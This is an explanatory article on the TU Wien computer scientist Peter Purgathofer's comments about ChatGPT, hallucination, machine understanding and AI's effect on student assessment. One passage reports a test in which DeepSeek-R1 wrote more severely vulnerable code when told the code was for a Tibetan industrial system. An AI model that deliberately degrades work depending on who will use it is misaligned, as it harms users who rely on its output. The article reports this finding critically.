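# Peter Purgathofer on ChatGPT and AI hype

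## Who Peter Purgathofer is and where the statements were made

Peter Purgathofer is a computer scientist at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. He works on the design of interactive systems and comments publicly on generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or code on request. His earliest known comments on ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, date from February 2023, less than three months after its release. Three concerns recur in his public comments. The first is that a machine can, without understanding, write text that reads like a competent person's answer whether or not it is true. (The meaning of "understanding" is disputed. It can be either reliable, flexible performance or a grasp of what words refer to.) The second is that a finished text no longer shows that its author did the work. The third is that people with money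 at stake exaggerate what AI can do.

Peter Purgathofer has spent almost an entire career at TU Wien. European Forum Alpbach, a yearly conference in the Tyrol, gives a curriculum vitae on its page *DI Dr. Peter PURGATHOFER*. It begins with informatics studies at TU Wien in 1982, followed by a doctorate between 1991 and 1995, with a year as a research assistant in Berlin, and then ten years as assistant professor. Purgathofer has been associate professor since 2005. The habilitation, a second qualification after the doctorate that German-speaking universities expect of their professors, was in "Interactive Systems". Purgathofer's personal website describes its subject as the history, theory and practice of design methods for interactive software. From 1996 to 2004 Purgathofer also led a laboratory that designed for outside clients, including the Ars Electronica Center and a computing centre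 of the German savings banks.

A designer of interactive systems studies the program and the person together, and the two together can do badly even when the program does well. Researchers who build AI models mostly study the system's performance, such as how many test questions it gets right, how fast, and at what cost. The titles of older papers on the university's staff page, TU Wien's *Peter Purgathofer*, reflect the designer's approach. A 2010 paper with Diane Salter concerns whether students in large lectures use laptops productively or get distracted by them. A 2014 paper with Naemi Luckner deals with how a website's layout influences the discussions people have there.

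Purgathofer took part in a similar debate earlier, over electronic voting. He gave two talks on it in 2007, one at a security conference, and his personal website mentions "strict opposition against e-voting". Austria tried e-voting in the student union elections of May 2009, and its Constitutional Court (VfGH) later considered the matter. A common argument against e-voting is that ordinary voters can't check the count, even if the program counts every vote correctly. It is not clear from the titles of Purgathofer's talks whether he made this argument.

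Purgathofer was already speaking and writing about AI before ChatGPT. In November 2017 he sat on a panel about the future of society under artificial intelligence, and gave a keynote in Graz on the responsibilities of designers, with algorithms as their "newest material". He also wrote a 2021 paper with Astrid Weiss and others on using the design of adversarial chatbots to bring computer science students to questions of ethics. His teaching makes software that writes essays a practical problem for him as well. TU Wien's page lists a paper on a class of 700 students, several on peer review in large courses, and a current seminar in scientific research and writing.

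### How a large language model produces an answer

A large language model, the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It has one to two trillion weights, according to introductory slides from Vienna's business university, WU Wien (2026).

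Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into numbers. The network then calculates the probability that each available token comes next. WU Wien's example is the German for "The cat is sitting on the ...", with sofa, table, carpet and town hall square as possible continuations. During training, the text already contains the correct continuation, so a program can score the guess. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the network gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5 and "town hall square" 0.05. The penalty is about 0.7 if the text continues with "sofa" and about 3 if it continues with "town hall square". The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The network picks up regularities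 of grammar and fact because they help it predict the next token, without anyone entering them by hand.

To get an answer, a user supplies a question *q*, and the model extends it one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the single steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid q,\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

At each step the software picks one of the probable next tokens, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Questions followed by answers are common in books and on websites, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question. No step checks whether the sentence is true. The same procedure produces both true statements and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

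A network trained only to predict the next word makes a poor assistant. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with five more quiz questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which uses human ratings or automatically checked answers. For the first ChatGPT, people wrote sample answers and ranked alternative ones. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in further training. With automatically checked answers, the model attempts a mathematics problem with a known result or writes a program that has to pass tests, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities reflect what raters preferred and what passed the checks as well as what people tend to write. The claim that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" therefore describes the output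 correctly but omits post-training.

Thomas Eiter of TU Wien objects in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist mehr als ChatGPT* (2024) that ChatGPT needs lengthy training on data to learn ethical behaviour. Eiter would rather control both the learning and the answers with logical or normative rules, which he expects to be safer and much more efficient.

Large language models had existed for years before November 2022, when ChatGPT opened them to anyone with a web browser. Users could type a request in ordinary language and get a fluent reply, free of charge and without knowing how to program. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Unterricht* (Schirmer, Berger and colleagues, 2023) says the topic reached Austrian schools suddenly, amid media hype, and drew reactions from outright rejection to glorification. At the education ministry's *Science Talk* panel in September 2023 (BMBWF, 2023), the moderator asked whether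 AI would replace part of people's mental work as the steam engine had replaced physical work. The Austrian Academy of Sciences prepared a briefing for members of parliament, *Generative KI* (ÖAW, 2023), whose subtitle offers "hype", "gamechanger" and "danger" as possible verdicts. The briefing warns of malicious code in thousands of slight variations and of fraud tailored to millions of individual citizens. It also traces the simulation of thought back to the "Turk", a supposed chess-playing machine from Vienna in 1769 that had a human player hidden inside.

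### The record of statements on AI

The public record of Purgathofer's views on AI consists of one set of workshop slides, one long podcast, the titles of talks and a series of short social media posts. No newspaper, radio or television interview with Purgathofer about ChatGPT has been found. TU Wien's staff page lists most of the talks below, and a calendar entry, TU Wien's *Evening Lecture 2025* (2025), lists one more.

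| Date | Statement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2023 | "chatGPT - what now?" | Workshop, with slides |
| 23 May 2024 | "Gesellschaft und KI" (Society and AI) | Podcast episode, 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 18 November 2024 | "Künstliche »Intelligenz«" (Artificial "Intelligence") | fuTUre fit Convention, Vienna |
| 4 December 2024 | "Digitale Kultur & AI" | Meeting on digital culture and scientific integrity, Vienna |
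| 12 December 2024 | "Research Ethics & AI: Tools and Mechanisms" | Expert mission on legislation for academic integrity |
| 22 January 2025 | "Digitale Kultur & AI in Lehre & Ethik" (... in Teaching and Ethics) | Event on academic writing and AI |
| 23 January 2025 | "Künstliche Intelligenz im Personalmanagement – des Computers neue Kleider" (AI in Personnel Management: The Computer's New Clothes) | Headquarters of the Austrian Federal Railways |
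| 12 June 2025 | TU Wien's AI strategy, as one of four speakers | Evening lecture for teaching staff |
| January to March 2026 | Short posts, several of them on AI | hci.social, a social network server |

The page lists one talk from 2026, given on 13 May. The talk's title is about open science and open source and does not mention AI.

The 2023 slides are the earliest source and cover text that sounds right and its effect on student writing. The podcast is by far the longest source. Its host, Klaudia Zotzmann-Koch (2024), lists the topics in *Gesellschaft und KI* as generative AI, legislation and lobbying, what people should learn at school, lies in crises, aesthetics, and what society wants in the first place. This list shows only which topics the two discussed.

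The talks are harder to use because their texts are not available. The university's record of *Künstliche »Intelligenz«* (2024) classes it as an event for a non-scientific audience and includes no text, and the staff page has no downloads for the other AI talks of that winter. The quotation marks around "Intelligence" suggest some distance from the word, and "the computer's new clothes" plays on Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", but titles are weak evidence of what a speaker said. The occasions are more informative. Three of the five talks between November 2024 and January 2025 were for events on academic integrity or academic writing, so by then people were asking Purgathofer about AI mainly as a problem for universities.

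The posts are short, but they are in Purgathofer's own words. A copy on another site covers 23 January to 2 March 2026. On 18 February Purgathofer reported, "despite my resistance", from a faculty-wide event on AI and the future of informatics, and passed on a colleague's motto, "Try before AI", which means attempting any task without AI first. Purgathofer explained that this would "probably" avoid some of the harm of handing one's thinking over, and that it gives the user a basis for judging the AI's output. The advice would hold even for a very good model, since it concerns the user's skill. Of these posts, this one shows most clearly how Purgathofer asks questions as a designer.

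On 20 February, Purgathofer quoted a test by the security company CrowdStrike. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, that it was writing code for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of code with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%, almost one and a half times the baseline. Purgathofer commented, "We are not even close to be concerned enough!" In a German post of 12 February, Purgathofer responded to the school authorities, who had said that pupils already learn about responsible use of AI in their digital education classes. Purgathofer corrected this to say that the classes *ought* to cover it, because most teachers lack the means to do so in any depth. In a post of 17 February, Purgathofer blamed an "overly excited money sector".

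On 6 February Purgathofer mentioned taking part in that week's "Radiokolleg", a series on the public radio station Ö1. The broadcast was about "the digitally forgotten", people whom digitisation has left behind, so it does not count as an interview about AI.

### The Austrian debate around these statements

Purgathofer was one of many academics in Vienna who spoke up in those months. In March 2023 the Digital Humanism Initiative (2023), a group of researchers from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities based at TU Wien, published a statement on ChatGPT. The group explains that ChatGPT estimates which words are likely to follow the previous ones, and that people readily project intelligence onto anything that produces language, because when humans produce language, somebody always means something by it. The Initiative then makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first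 is about grasping what words refer to: ChatGPT has no human understanding of questions or answers and no notion of what a fact is. The second is about performance: it lacks "reasoning and abstraction capabilities". This second claim describes the models of early 2023, before developers made heavy use of automatically checked answers in training, and it has held up far less well than the first.

Most of the statement is about power. The Initiative calls the release a huge field experiment on users without their consent, fears for the abilities of young people who take shortcuts in learning, and objects that a few companies decide where the research goes. It accepts many good uses, from translation to drug discovery, provided the software assists people rather than replacing them. It demands that such AI be "a public social good and democratically governed". The statement does not mention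 Purgathofer, so it provides context but cannot be taken as Purgathofer's own opinion.

The press also regularly featured other experts from TU Wien. The university's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CAIML) lists media appearances from January 2023 to May 2025, but only by its own people, which may be why Purgathofer is not included. Ten days before the "what now?" workshop, the newspaper Der Standard interviewed the centre's co-head, Stefan Woltran, about AI and education. CAIML's notice of the interview uses the newspaper's headline as its title, *Stefan Woltran: "I'm also skeptical about the euphoria"*. In September 2024, Die Presse published an interview with Woltran under a headline that questioned whether AI was a revolution for research and called it "a very powerful tool" instead. Clemens Heitzinger, a colleague at the centre, appeared mostly to discuss medical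 uses, such as treatment plans for sepsis in May 2023. Sarah Spiekermann of the business university criticized the experts themselves. In *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), an interview with the weekly magazine Profil, Spiekermann remarked that the public credits people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk with deeper insight because they have access to things nobody else can follow.

The sceptical vocabulary has since spread well beyond computer science. In July 2026 the law professor and hospital director Meinhard Lukas told the newspaper Kurier that "AI is not much more than a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic parrot" is a well-known phrase for a system that strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. Lukas, who is also involved in Upper Austria's AI strategy, complains in the interview (Lindorfer and Hager, 2026, *Meinhard Lukas*) that legal AI has trouble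 telling which version of a law applied at what time. He says experienced lawyers spot the nonsense at once, while first-year students approach it quite differently. But he also always has an AI application open to help him put things more concisely, and he calls AI a great source of information in every respect.

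## Can a system write plausible text without understanding it?

Purgathofer's workshop slides from February 2023 include ChatGPT's answers to two historical questions. When asked whether the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had worked at TU Wien, ChatGPT gave two contradictory accounts of his career. The other question was about a 1911 murder case that never happened, and ChatGPT named the dead professor as Friedrich Waismann.

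Wittgenstein never held a post at TU Wien. He was born in Vienna in 1889, studied engineering in Berlin and Manchester, and moved to Cambridge in 1911 to work with Bertrand Russell. After the First World War he taught in village schools in Lower Austria and helped design a house in Vienna for his sister. He returned to Cambridge in 1929 and later became a professor there. Because he had trained as an engineer and had worked in Vienna, a reader who didn't know his life would have little reason to doubt that he had worked at the city's technical university. Waismann was also a real Viennese philosopher, and knew Wittgenstein well, but he was born in 1896 and was a schoolboy of about fifteen in 1911. He died in Oxford in 1959.

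The murder question has a false premise, since there was no murder. The model continues whatever question it gets, including any false premise. People who ask for a victim's name are nearly always asking about a real case, and the text that follows such a question usually gives a name. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model assigns a probability of 10% to "I know of no such case" and 2% to each of forty Viennese scholars. No single scholar is likely, but the model will name one of them eight times out of ten. If someone asks again, it will probably name a different one. The same randomness can lead it to describe two different careers for the same philosopher. A real murder may have influenced the choice of Waismann, though this is a guess. In 1936 a former student shot the philosopher Moritz Schlick, with whom Waismann had worked, at the University of Vienna.

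Sarkar (2025) objects to demonstrations with "stupid AI answers". He argues that people who ask a chatbot such questions want something to talk about rather than a correct answer. Together they imagine a user who would fall for the answer, and set themselves apart from that user. Sarkar advises researchers not to use these answers as rhetorical devices, because this can undermine concern about genuine risks and failures. The objection partly applies here, since the person asking knew that the murder was invented, and two answers can't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. But the Waismann answer isn't obviously stupid, and a student who mistakenly included a wrong date or event in a question could easily fall for it, as Sarkar's imagined user would.

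### The argument from plausibility

The argument that the example illustrates has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train the model to continue text plausibly.
2. A plausible text can be false.
3. Writing plausible text does not require understanding.
4. Therefore the fluency of an answer is no reason to trust it.

In 2023 Purgathofer published a list of concerns from a faculty workshop on ChatGPT, with references he added, in *the ninth post where i try to collect ethical aspects*. He writes that a language model's output has "no factual basis per se" and comes from statistical inference, so the model "says very wrong things with great authority". The post covers the training, the difference between plausible and true, and the warning about fluency, but not the claim about understanding. That claim comes from two papers by the linguist Emily Bender, one written with Alexander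 Koller in 2020 and one with several co-authors in 2021. Purgathofer cites only the 2021 paper, and only on whether language models can be so big that they become dangerous.

He also considers a way around the problem, in which the model rewrites a text the user has already written. The user then supplies the facts and the model supplies the language "skills" (his quotation marks). This fits the argument well, because it relies on the model only for fluency.

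The conclusion follows even without the claim about understanding. What matters is whether true answers are more often fluent than false ones. Let *T* mean that an answer is true and *F* that it is fluent. Then, by Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(T\mid F)}{P(\neg T\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid T)}{P(F\mid \neg T)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

The left side is the odds that a fluent answer is true. The last fraction is the odds before the reader considers the style, and the middle fraction compares how often true and false answers are fluent. Among human writers the middle fraction is usually above one, because people who know little about a subject tend to write about it vaguely or clumsily. A chatbot can write about an invented victim as smoothly as about a real one, so for chatbots the fraction is close to one and fluency barely changes the odds. The odds may still be very good because of the model's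 record, for example if it has got 98 of 100 similar questions right.

The claim about understanding still helps answer one objection, namely that nobody could write so well about a subject without understanding it, and that those who understand a subject are usually right about it.

### Training for correct answers

The premise about training leaves out post-training, which can favour correct answers over merely plausible ones. This works best in mathematics and programming, where programs can often check the answers. They can't check most questions about the lives of Austrian philosophers, and a human rater may not know the answer either.

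Scoring can also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain. Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

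$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that gave Waismann a probability of 2% would expect to lose almost three points by naming him, and would do better to admit ignorance.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mechanism that could produce this kind of error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. Some patterns of activity in the network lead by default to a refusal to answer. Others, which respond to familiar names, suppress the refusal. If the name is familiar but the requested fact is not, these patterns can still suppress the refusal, and the model guesses. "Wittgenstein" is a very familiar name, but ChatGPT is a different network, so the finding shows only how such an error could arise.

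Some philosophers think "hallucination" is the wrong word for these errors. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit*, an essay on a Springer Nature website, replies that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that isn't an agent, and that the danger is AI that simulates expertise without logical grounding. The work on scoring suggests that "indifferent" is too strong as a general description, because developers can penalize false answers in training, and the size of the penalty affects how often the model guesses.

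### Two meanings of understanding

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey with them, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained on words alone cannot learn this relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or anything like one. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, apply the idea to large language models and add that readers supply the meaning of the output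 themselves.

The octopus is supposed not to know what words refer to, and this shows when it fails to give useful advice about a bear. A current chatbot would succeed, since the internet is full of such advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice comes from people who knew what a bear was. That may be so, but then the bear task no longer tests whether a system knows what words refer to.

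*Machines with a pinch of common sense* (University of Passau, 2025) summarises a public lecture in which two linguists at the same chair disagreed about this question. They imagine a robot with a language model in it that passes the salt when a person at the kitchen table asks for it. Johann-Mattis List says that the robot has not understood the request. He calls language models con artists and compares them with John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. List distinguishes ability from understanding. He can juggle certain complicated patterns, for example, without being sure that he understands them in every detail.

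Christian Bentz says that a robot that passes the salt when asked "Could you pass me the salt?" has understood what the speaker meant, because the question is a polite command. He accepts that the robot is predicting, but says it predicts people's intentions as well as their words. He starts from a 1950 experiment in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had his wife Betty guess a text letter by letter, to measure how predictable English is. Bentz says that language models now predict language better than people do.

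Bentz mostly uses "understanding" to mean reliable, flexible performance, while List uses it to mean something that performance cannot establish, so both can be right about the robot. The difference is especially clear in Searle's room, where the person is assumed to answer perfectly, unlike the octopus, which eventually makes a mistake. No test result could therefore count against Searle. Bentz's example also favours his side, because a robot that hands over the salt connects the word with the thing, while a chatbot trained only on text does not.

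According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *ChatGPT, do you get what I'm saying*, ChatGPT learns the order of words without knowing what they mean, just as someone can by walking past the same banner every day in a foreign country. The comparison is too weak because chatbots write new sentences for new occasions all the time, while the passer-by can only copy the banner.

The argument from plausibility rests on a modest premise that still holds, namely that plausible text does not require understanding. If understanding means reliable performance, the Waismann answer proves the premise, because ChatGPT produced a competent-sounding sentence and got the facts wrong. The premise does not imply that every system that writes plausible text lacks understanding. Whether any of them grasps what words refer to remains open, and test scores are unlikely to settle it.

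### Average text and new problems

Purgathofer's post also passes on a worry about mediocrity, which it introduces with "It was suggested". The worry is that ChatGPT mostly writes "average" text, and that as this text fills more of the internet and the training data of later models, their writing will drift further towards the average. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found an effect of this kind. When each generation of a model learned from the output of the previous one, unusual content disappeared first. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the damage stays limited if developers add generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Post-training on checked answers weakens the worry further for mathematics and programming, because the reward there does not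 depend on what most people write. The worry remains more plausible for essays and other prose.

In the post, Purgathofer does not make the much stronger claim that language models can only recombine existing text and therefore cannot solve new problems. He does call ChatGPT's output a "statistical mash-up of a large number of similar texts", but in a remark about authorship and plagiarism.

The stronger claim is false. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes a system called FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs, a second program runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model to build on. The system found a larger "cap set" (a set of points in a certain kind of grid, no three of them on a line) in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known before. The language model didn't do this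 alone, since the scoring program threw out its many bad ideas, but the model could not have copied the result from an existing text.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, sets new problems that require full written proofs. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. They could not simply have remembered the solutions, so the result shows flexible performance on new problems, which is one of the two things people mean by understanding. It doesn't show that a model can choose a worthwhile research question, because contest problems are well defined.

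None of this makes fluency a more reliable sign of truth. Olympiad graders give marks for correct steps regardless of how well a proof reads, and FunSearch relied on a program that tested every candidate.

### Reliability on easy questions

The same kind of system can still fail at things most people find easy. In 2024 many users noticed that chatbots counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. The network receives tokens rather than single letters, so its input does not directly show the spelling.

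Other errors appear on some tries and not others, because the software picks tokens with some randomness. Even a small error rate then adds up over repeated tries. If a model fails at random on 3% of tries (an invented figure), the probability that it answers a question correctly five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. A model that always failed on the same 3% of questions would still answer the other 97% correctly every time. Random errors also keep users from learning which questions to avoid.

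Questions about the news are closer to everyday use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. These figures come from the same year as the olympiad medals. The slides from WU Wien quote the computer scientist Chris Welty, who said there in 2014 that artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence in how it makes mistakes. A person who could solve olympiad problems would have no trouble looking up who is pope. A model can work out a proof by reasoning and check it, but to answer who is pope it has to find a current source and use it correctly.

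Purgathofer's two questions call for the same skill. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) found that the models of that time struggled with both false premises and facts that change quickly, and that giving them search results helped considerably. A current chatbot with web search would very probably get Wittgenstein's career right, because many websites describe it. The question about the murder of 1911 is harder, because the murder did not happen and hardly any web page would say so. The chatbot would have to conclude from the lack of results that the question was mistaken. Its search would also turn up Schlick, a professor who was murdered in Vienna in 1936. A good answer would mention him as the case the user might have had in mind, without moving his death to 1911.

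## When a finished text no longer shows that someone did the work

Purgathofer's February 2023 workshop slides contain two phrases about student writing, "Artifact as proxy of process" and "Artifact as proof of work". Teachers want to know whether a student has read and thought about something. They can't watch this happen, so they grade the resulting text. This worked reasonably well as long as few students could produce the text without doing the thinking.

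In computing, "proof of work" is the answer to a calculation that is hard to do but easy to check. Bitcoin relies on it, and an early proposal would have made email senders do such a calculation for every message, so that sending spam would take too much computation. A student essay used to have a similar property, since it took days to write and perhaps twenty minutes to mark. It was never perfect proof that the student had done the work, because students could copy from each other or pay a ghostwriter.

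For a hypothetical first-semester worksheet, students read an article on why people struggle with ticket machines, summarise its argument in five sentences, name the weakest step and add an example from their own lives. If the answers are good, the teacher infers that whoever wrote them understood the article well enough to explain and criticise it, and that the student wrote them. Once a chatbot can fill in the worksheet, good answers no longer support either inference. Asking for a personal example doesn't help much, because a chatbot can easily invent one, such as a queue at Vienna's main station.

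Suppose that 80 of 100 students do the work and 72 of them hand in a good worksheet (these figures are also invented). Of the other 20, two hand in a good one by copying. Students who did the work then account for 72 of the 74 good worksheets, or 97%. If a chatbot lets 19 of those 20 hand in a good worksheet, the share falls to 79%. An easy shortcut also tempts more students to skip the work. If only half the class does the work, with the same success rates, slightly less than half of the good worksheets come from students who did it. Stricter marking makes this worse, because it mostly fails students who wrote their own answers.

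On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release and before the workshop, Purgathofer (2022), in *the role of chatgpt in teaching and learning*, advertised a bachelor's thesis on this problem. He expected that asking students to summarise something would soon be "a completely useless assignment", and saw the same risk for introductory programming. The student was to develop remedies for first-semester courses with more than 500 students, where a teacher can't talk to everyone.

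### Telling generated text from human text

The slides also show the abstract of Purgathofer's 2006 paper "Is informatics a design discipline?" next to another abstract for the same title, presumably written by ChatGPT. An abstract summarizes finished work, so readers assume that the paper exists. In this case, a reader could almost guess the content from the title. Anyone familiar with the usual form of an abstract could write a passable one without having written the paper, and a chatbot can reproduce that form very well.

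In a study quoted on the slides, Gao and colleagues tested this by taking 50 real abstracts from medical journals and having ChatGPT write others for the same titles. Reviewers recognised 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones, although they knew that some were fake. At those rates, a teacher who received 100 texts, ten of them generated, would catch about seven and accuse about thirteen honest authors. The study is now dated, since it tested the first ChatGPT and readers who had hardly seen any generated text.

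Practised readers have since done much better. In 2025 Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by AI. The majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article, while people who rarely used chatbots did little better than chance. Jabarian and Imas tested detection software the same year and found that the best commercial program had error rates close to zero. So the common claim that nobody can detect AI text is out of date, at least for text that a student copies straight from a chatbot.

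Even better detectors can't show that a student did the work, because they analyze the wording. They may well clear a student who takes the argument from a chatbot and writes it out in their own words. They may also flag a student who does all the thinking and lets a chatbot polish the language, a use Purgathofer himself considered in 2023.

A case at Brown University in the United States shows how a grade can lose its value. Roberto Serrano allowed a take-home midterm in a course on mathematical economics. The average was 96, compared with 60s to 80s in earlier years, according to Svrluga (2026) in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*. Nearly half the class had a perfect score. ChatGPT solved one problem in an oddly convoluted way, and so did many students. Serrano then announced a supervised, in-person final. Deming (2026) reports in *The education of an AI skeptic* that many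 students dropped the course and the average fell to 49. The two exams had different questions, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the cheating. But when nearly half the class has full marks, the teacher can't tell from the grades who learned the material, even if some of those students were honest.

### The "authenticity crisis"

Readers outside universities also treat a finished text as evidence of work. The notes to the May 2024 podcast quote Purgathofer as saying that we are in "a full-blown authenticity crisis". He was responding to a 404 Media report, *AI Generated Kara Swisher Biographies Flood Amazon*. Swisher, an American technology journalist, had just published a memoir. One result below it in Amazon's search was a biography of Swisher by a Jane Coelho, with a different woman on the cover. In the previous few weeks, Coelho had also published biographies of a British politician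 and the actor Tom Selleck.

Swisher found "dozens and dozens" of such books, according to the Press Herald, and the one she examined closely had generic descriptions in place of facts and anecdotes. She complained to Amazon's chief executive and got the books removed. KPBS's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024) points out that most authors can't do that. For Indicator's *Amazon is selling hundreds of seemingly AI generated biographies for children*, a reporter later sent Amazon a list of suspect titles, and the company had removed 198 by the time the article appeared.

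A text's authenticity depends on who made it and with what effort, not on whether it is accurate. Swisher's memoir would still be authentic if she had misremembered a date. A generated biography with every date right would still mislead buyers who thought somebody had spent years researching it. Eliminating hallucinations would therefore not solve the authenticity problem, and might make it worse, since mistakes are one of the few signs that a book was generated.

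Authenticity matters a great deal in a memoir or an eyewitness report, where the reader relies on the author having been there. It also matters for accuracy when readers can't check the facts themselves and have to trust that the author did. It matters little in a railway timetable, if the times are right.

"Full-blown crisis" may have overstated the problem in 2024. The fake Swisher books were crude enough that a buyer could have spotted them from the cover. They annoyed Swisher and cost some customers money. But they cost almost nothing to produce, so a seller needs only a few careless buyers to make a profit, and better models make the fakes harder to spot.

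### Assessment that includes the author

Teachers can respond by assessing something other than the text, and in Austria this has begun. Weiss (2026), in *KI an Unis*, quotes Margarethe Rammerstorfer, vice-rector of Vienna's business university, as saying that simply collecting written work is no longer viable. In many courses there, students work in groups and present the result, then each group discusses it with the teachers for an hour. Rammerstorfer calls this enormously laborious. In a course of 500 students in groups of four, the discussions would take 125 hours.

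Laura Gandlgruber of the University of Vienna suggests research diaries and smaller tasks during the semester to make the work visible. These scale better than conversations, but a chatbot can also write a diary, so the teacher would still be inferring the process from a text. A conversation is harder to fake because the teacher can ask a question that the student hasn't prepared for.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying something in between by requiring a video for each paper at its 2027 conference, in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, so authors might be unable to explain their results or answer basic questions. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible. Authors may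 use AI to help with the slides but not to present.

The committee lets everyone use AI and still judges mainly the paper. But it no longer assumes that authors understand a good paper they submit, so it asks for separate evidence that they do. The rules aren't entirely consistent about how much this evidence counts. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk. An author could also rehearse a script written by AI, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask questions.

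A conference can manage the extra work. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number. Watching one 25-minute video for each would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. A lecturer with 500 first-semester students has no committee to share the work. The STOC committee calls its rules experiments, and it will only learn at the conference whether the authors can answer questions.

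### Trying first

Assessment can show a teacher whether students have learned something, but it gives students no guidance on using AI when nobody is checking. In February 2026, Purgathofer passed on a colleague's motto that applies there, "Try before AI". It sums up one of Purgathofer's "personal AI-safeguards", which was meant to help one keep doing one's own thinking and be able to judge the output.

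Research on learning with AI partly supports the first reason. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of a collection of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met their standard for causal evidence. They distinguish using AI to produce work from using it to support learning, for example by asking for explanations. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but then showed little understanding of the solution.

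The review also describes a study of an American mathematics platform that comes very close to Purgathofer's worry about proof of work. Some practice problems on the platform consist of text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others use graphs, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems, apparently because they had handed in practice work that they hadn't done themselves.

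Explanations and guided practice did better than having the work done for the student. Several studies found gains from them, while others found no advantage over ordinary materials. A large trial that appeared after the review's cut-off found harm. It gave some of 2,379 American undergraduates access to an AI tutor built into their courses, and their final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. A drop of that size would take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 36th percentile. Participation in the university's online learning system fell even more sharply. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reproduces the trial's abstract, which suggests that the tutor may have displaced other ways of studying.

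These studies compare students with and without AI, or different ways of using it. There is less evidence on the order of steps, which is what the motto is about. Walker and colleagues call the results on when to offer AI support inconsistent, but they report that working independently before consulting AI can reduce people's trust in it. This fits Purgathofer's second reason but doesn't prove it, because lower trust only helps when the AI is wrong. A student with a basis for judging the output would doubt only the bad answers.

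Deming gives nearly the same advice, to "do your own thinking first", but is more optimistic about what follows. Of the 75 studies he read, 49 had broadly positive results, 16 were mixed or found no effect, and 10 were negative. To check whether researchers might be hiding bad results, he looked at 14 studies that had registered their plans in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same share as in the whole set. That is reassuring, but with only 14 studies the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. The reliability of the count also depends on the quality of the studies. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in studies that pool the evidence on AI in education, all of which were favourable.

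On balance, "Try before AI" is sensible advice with modest evidence behind it. It requires little besides time, and the harm with the strongest evidence comes from the habit it discourages. Its weakness is that it relies on self-control, since a student who skips the attempt can hand in the same text as one who tried first.

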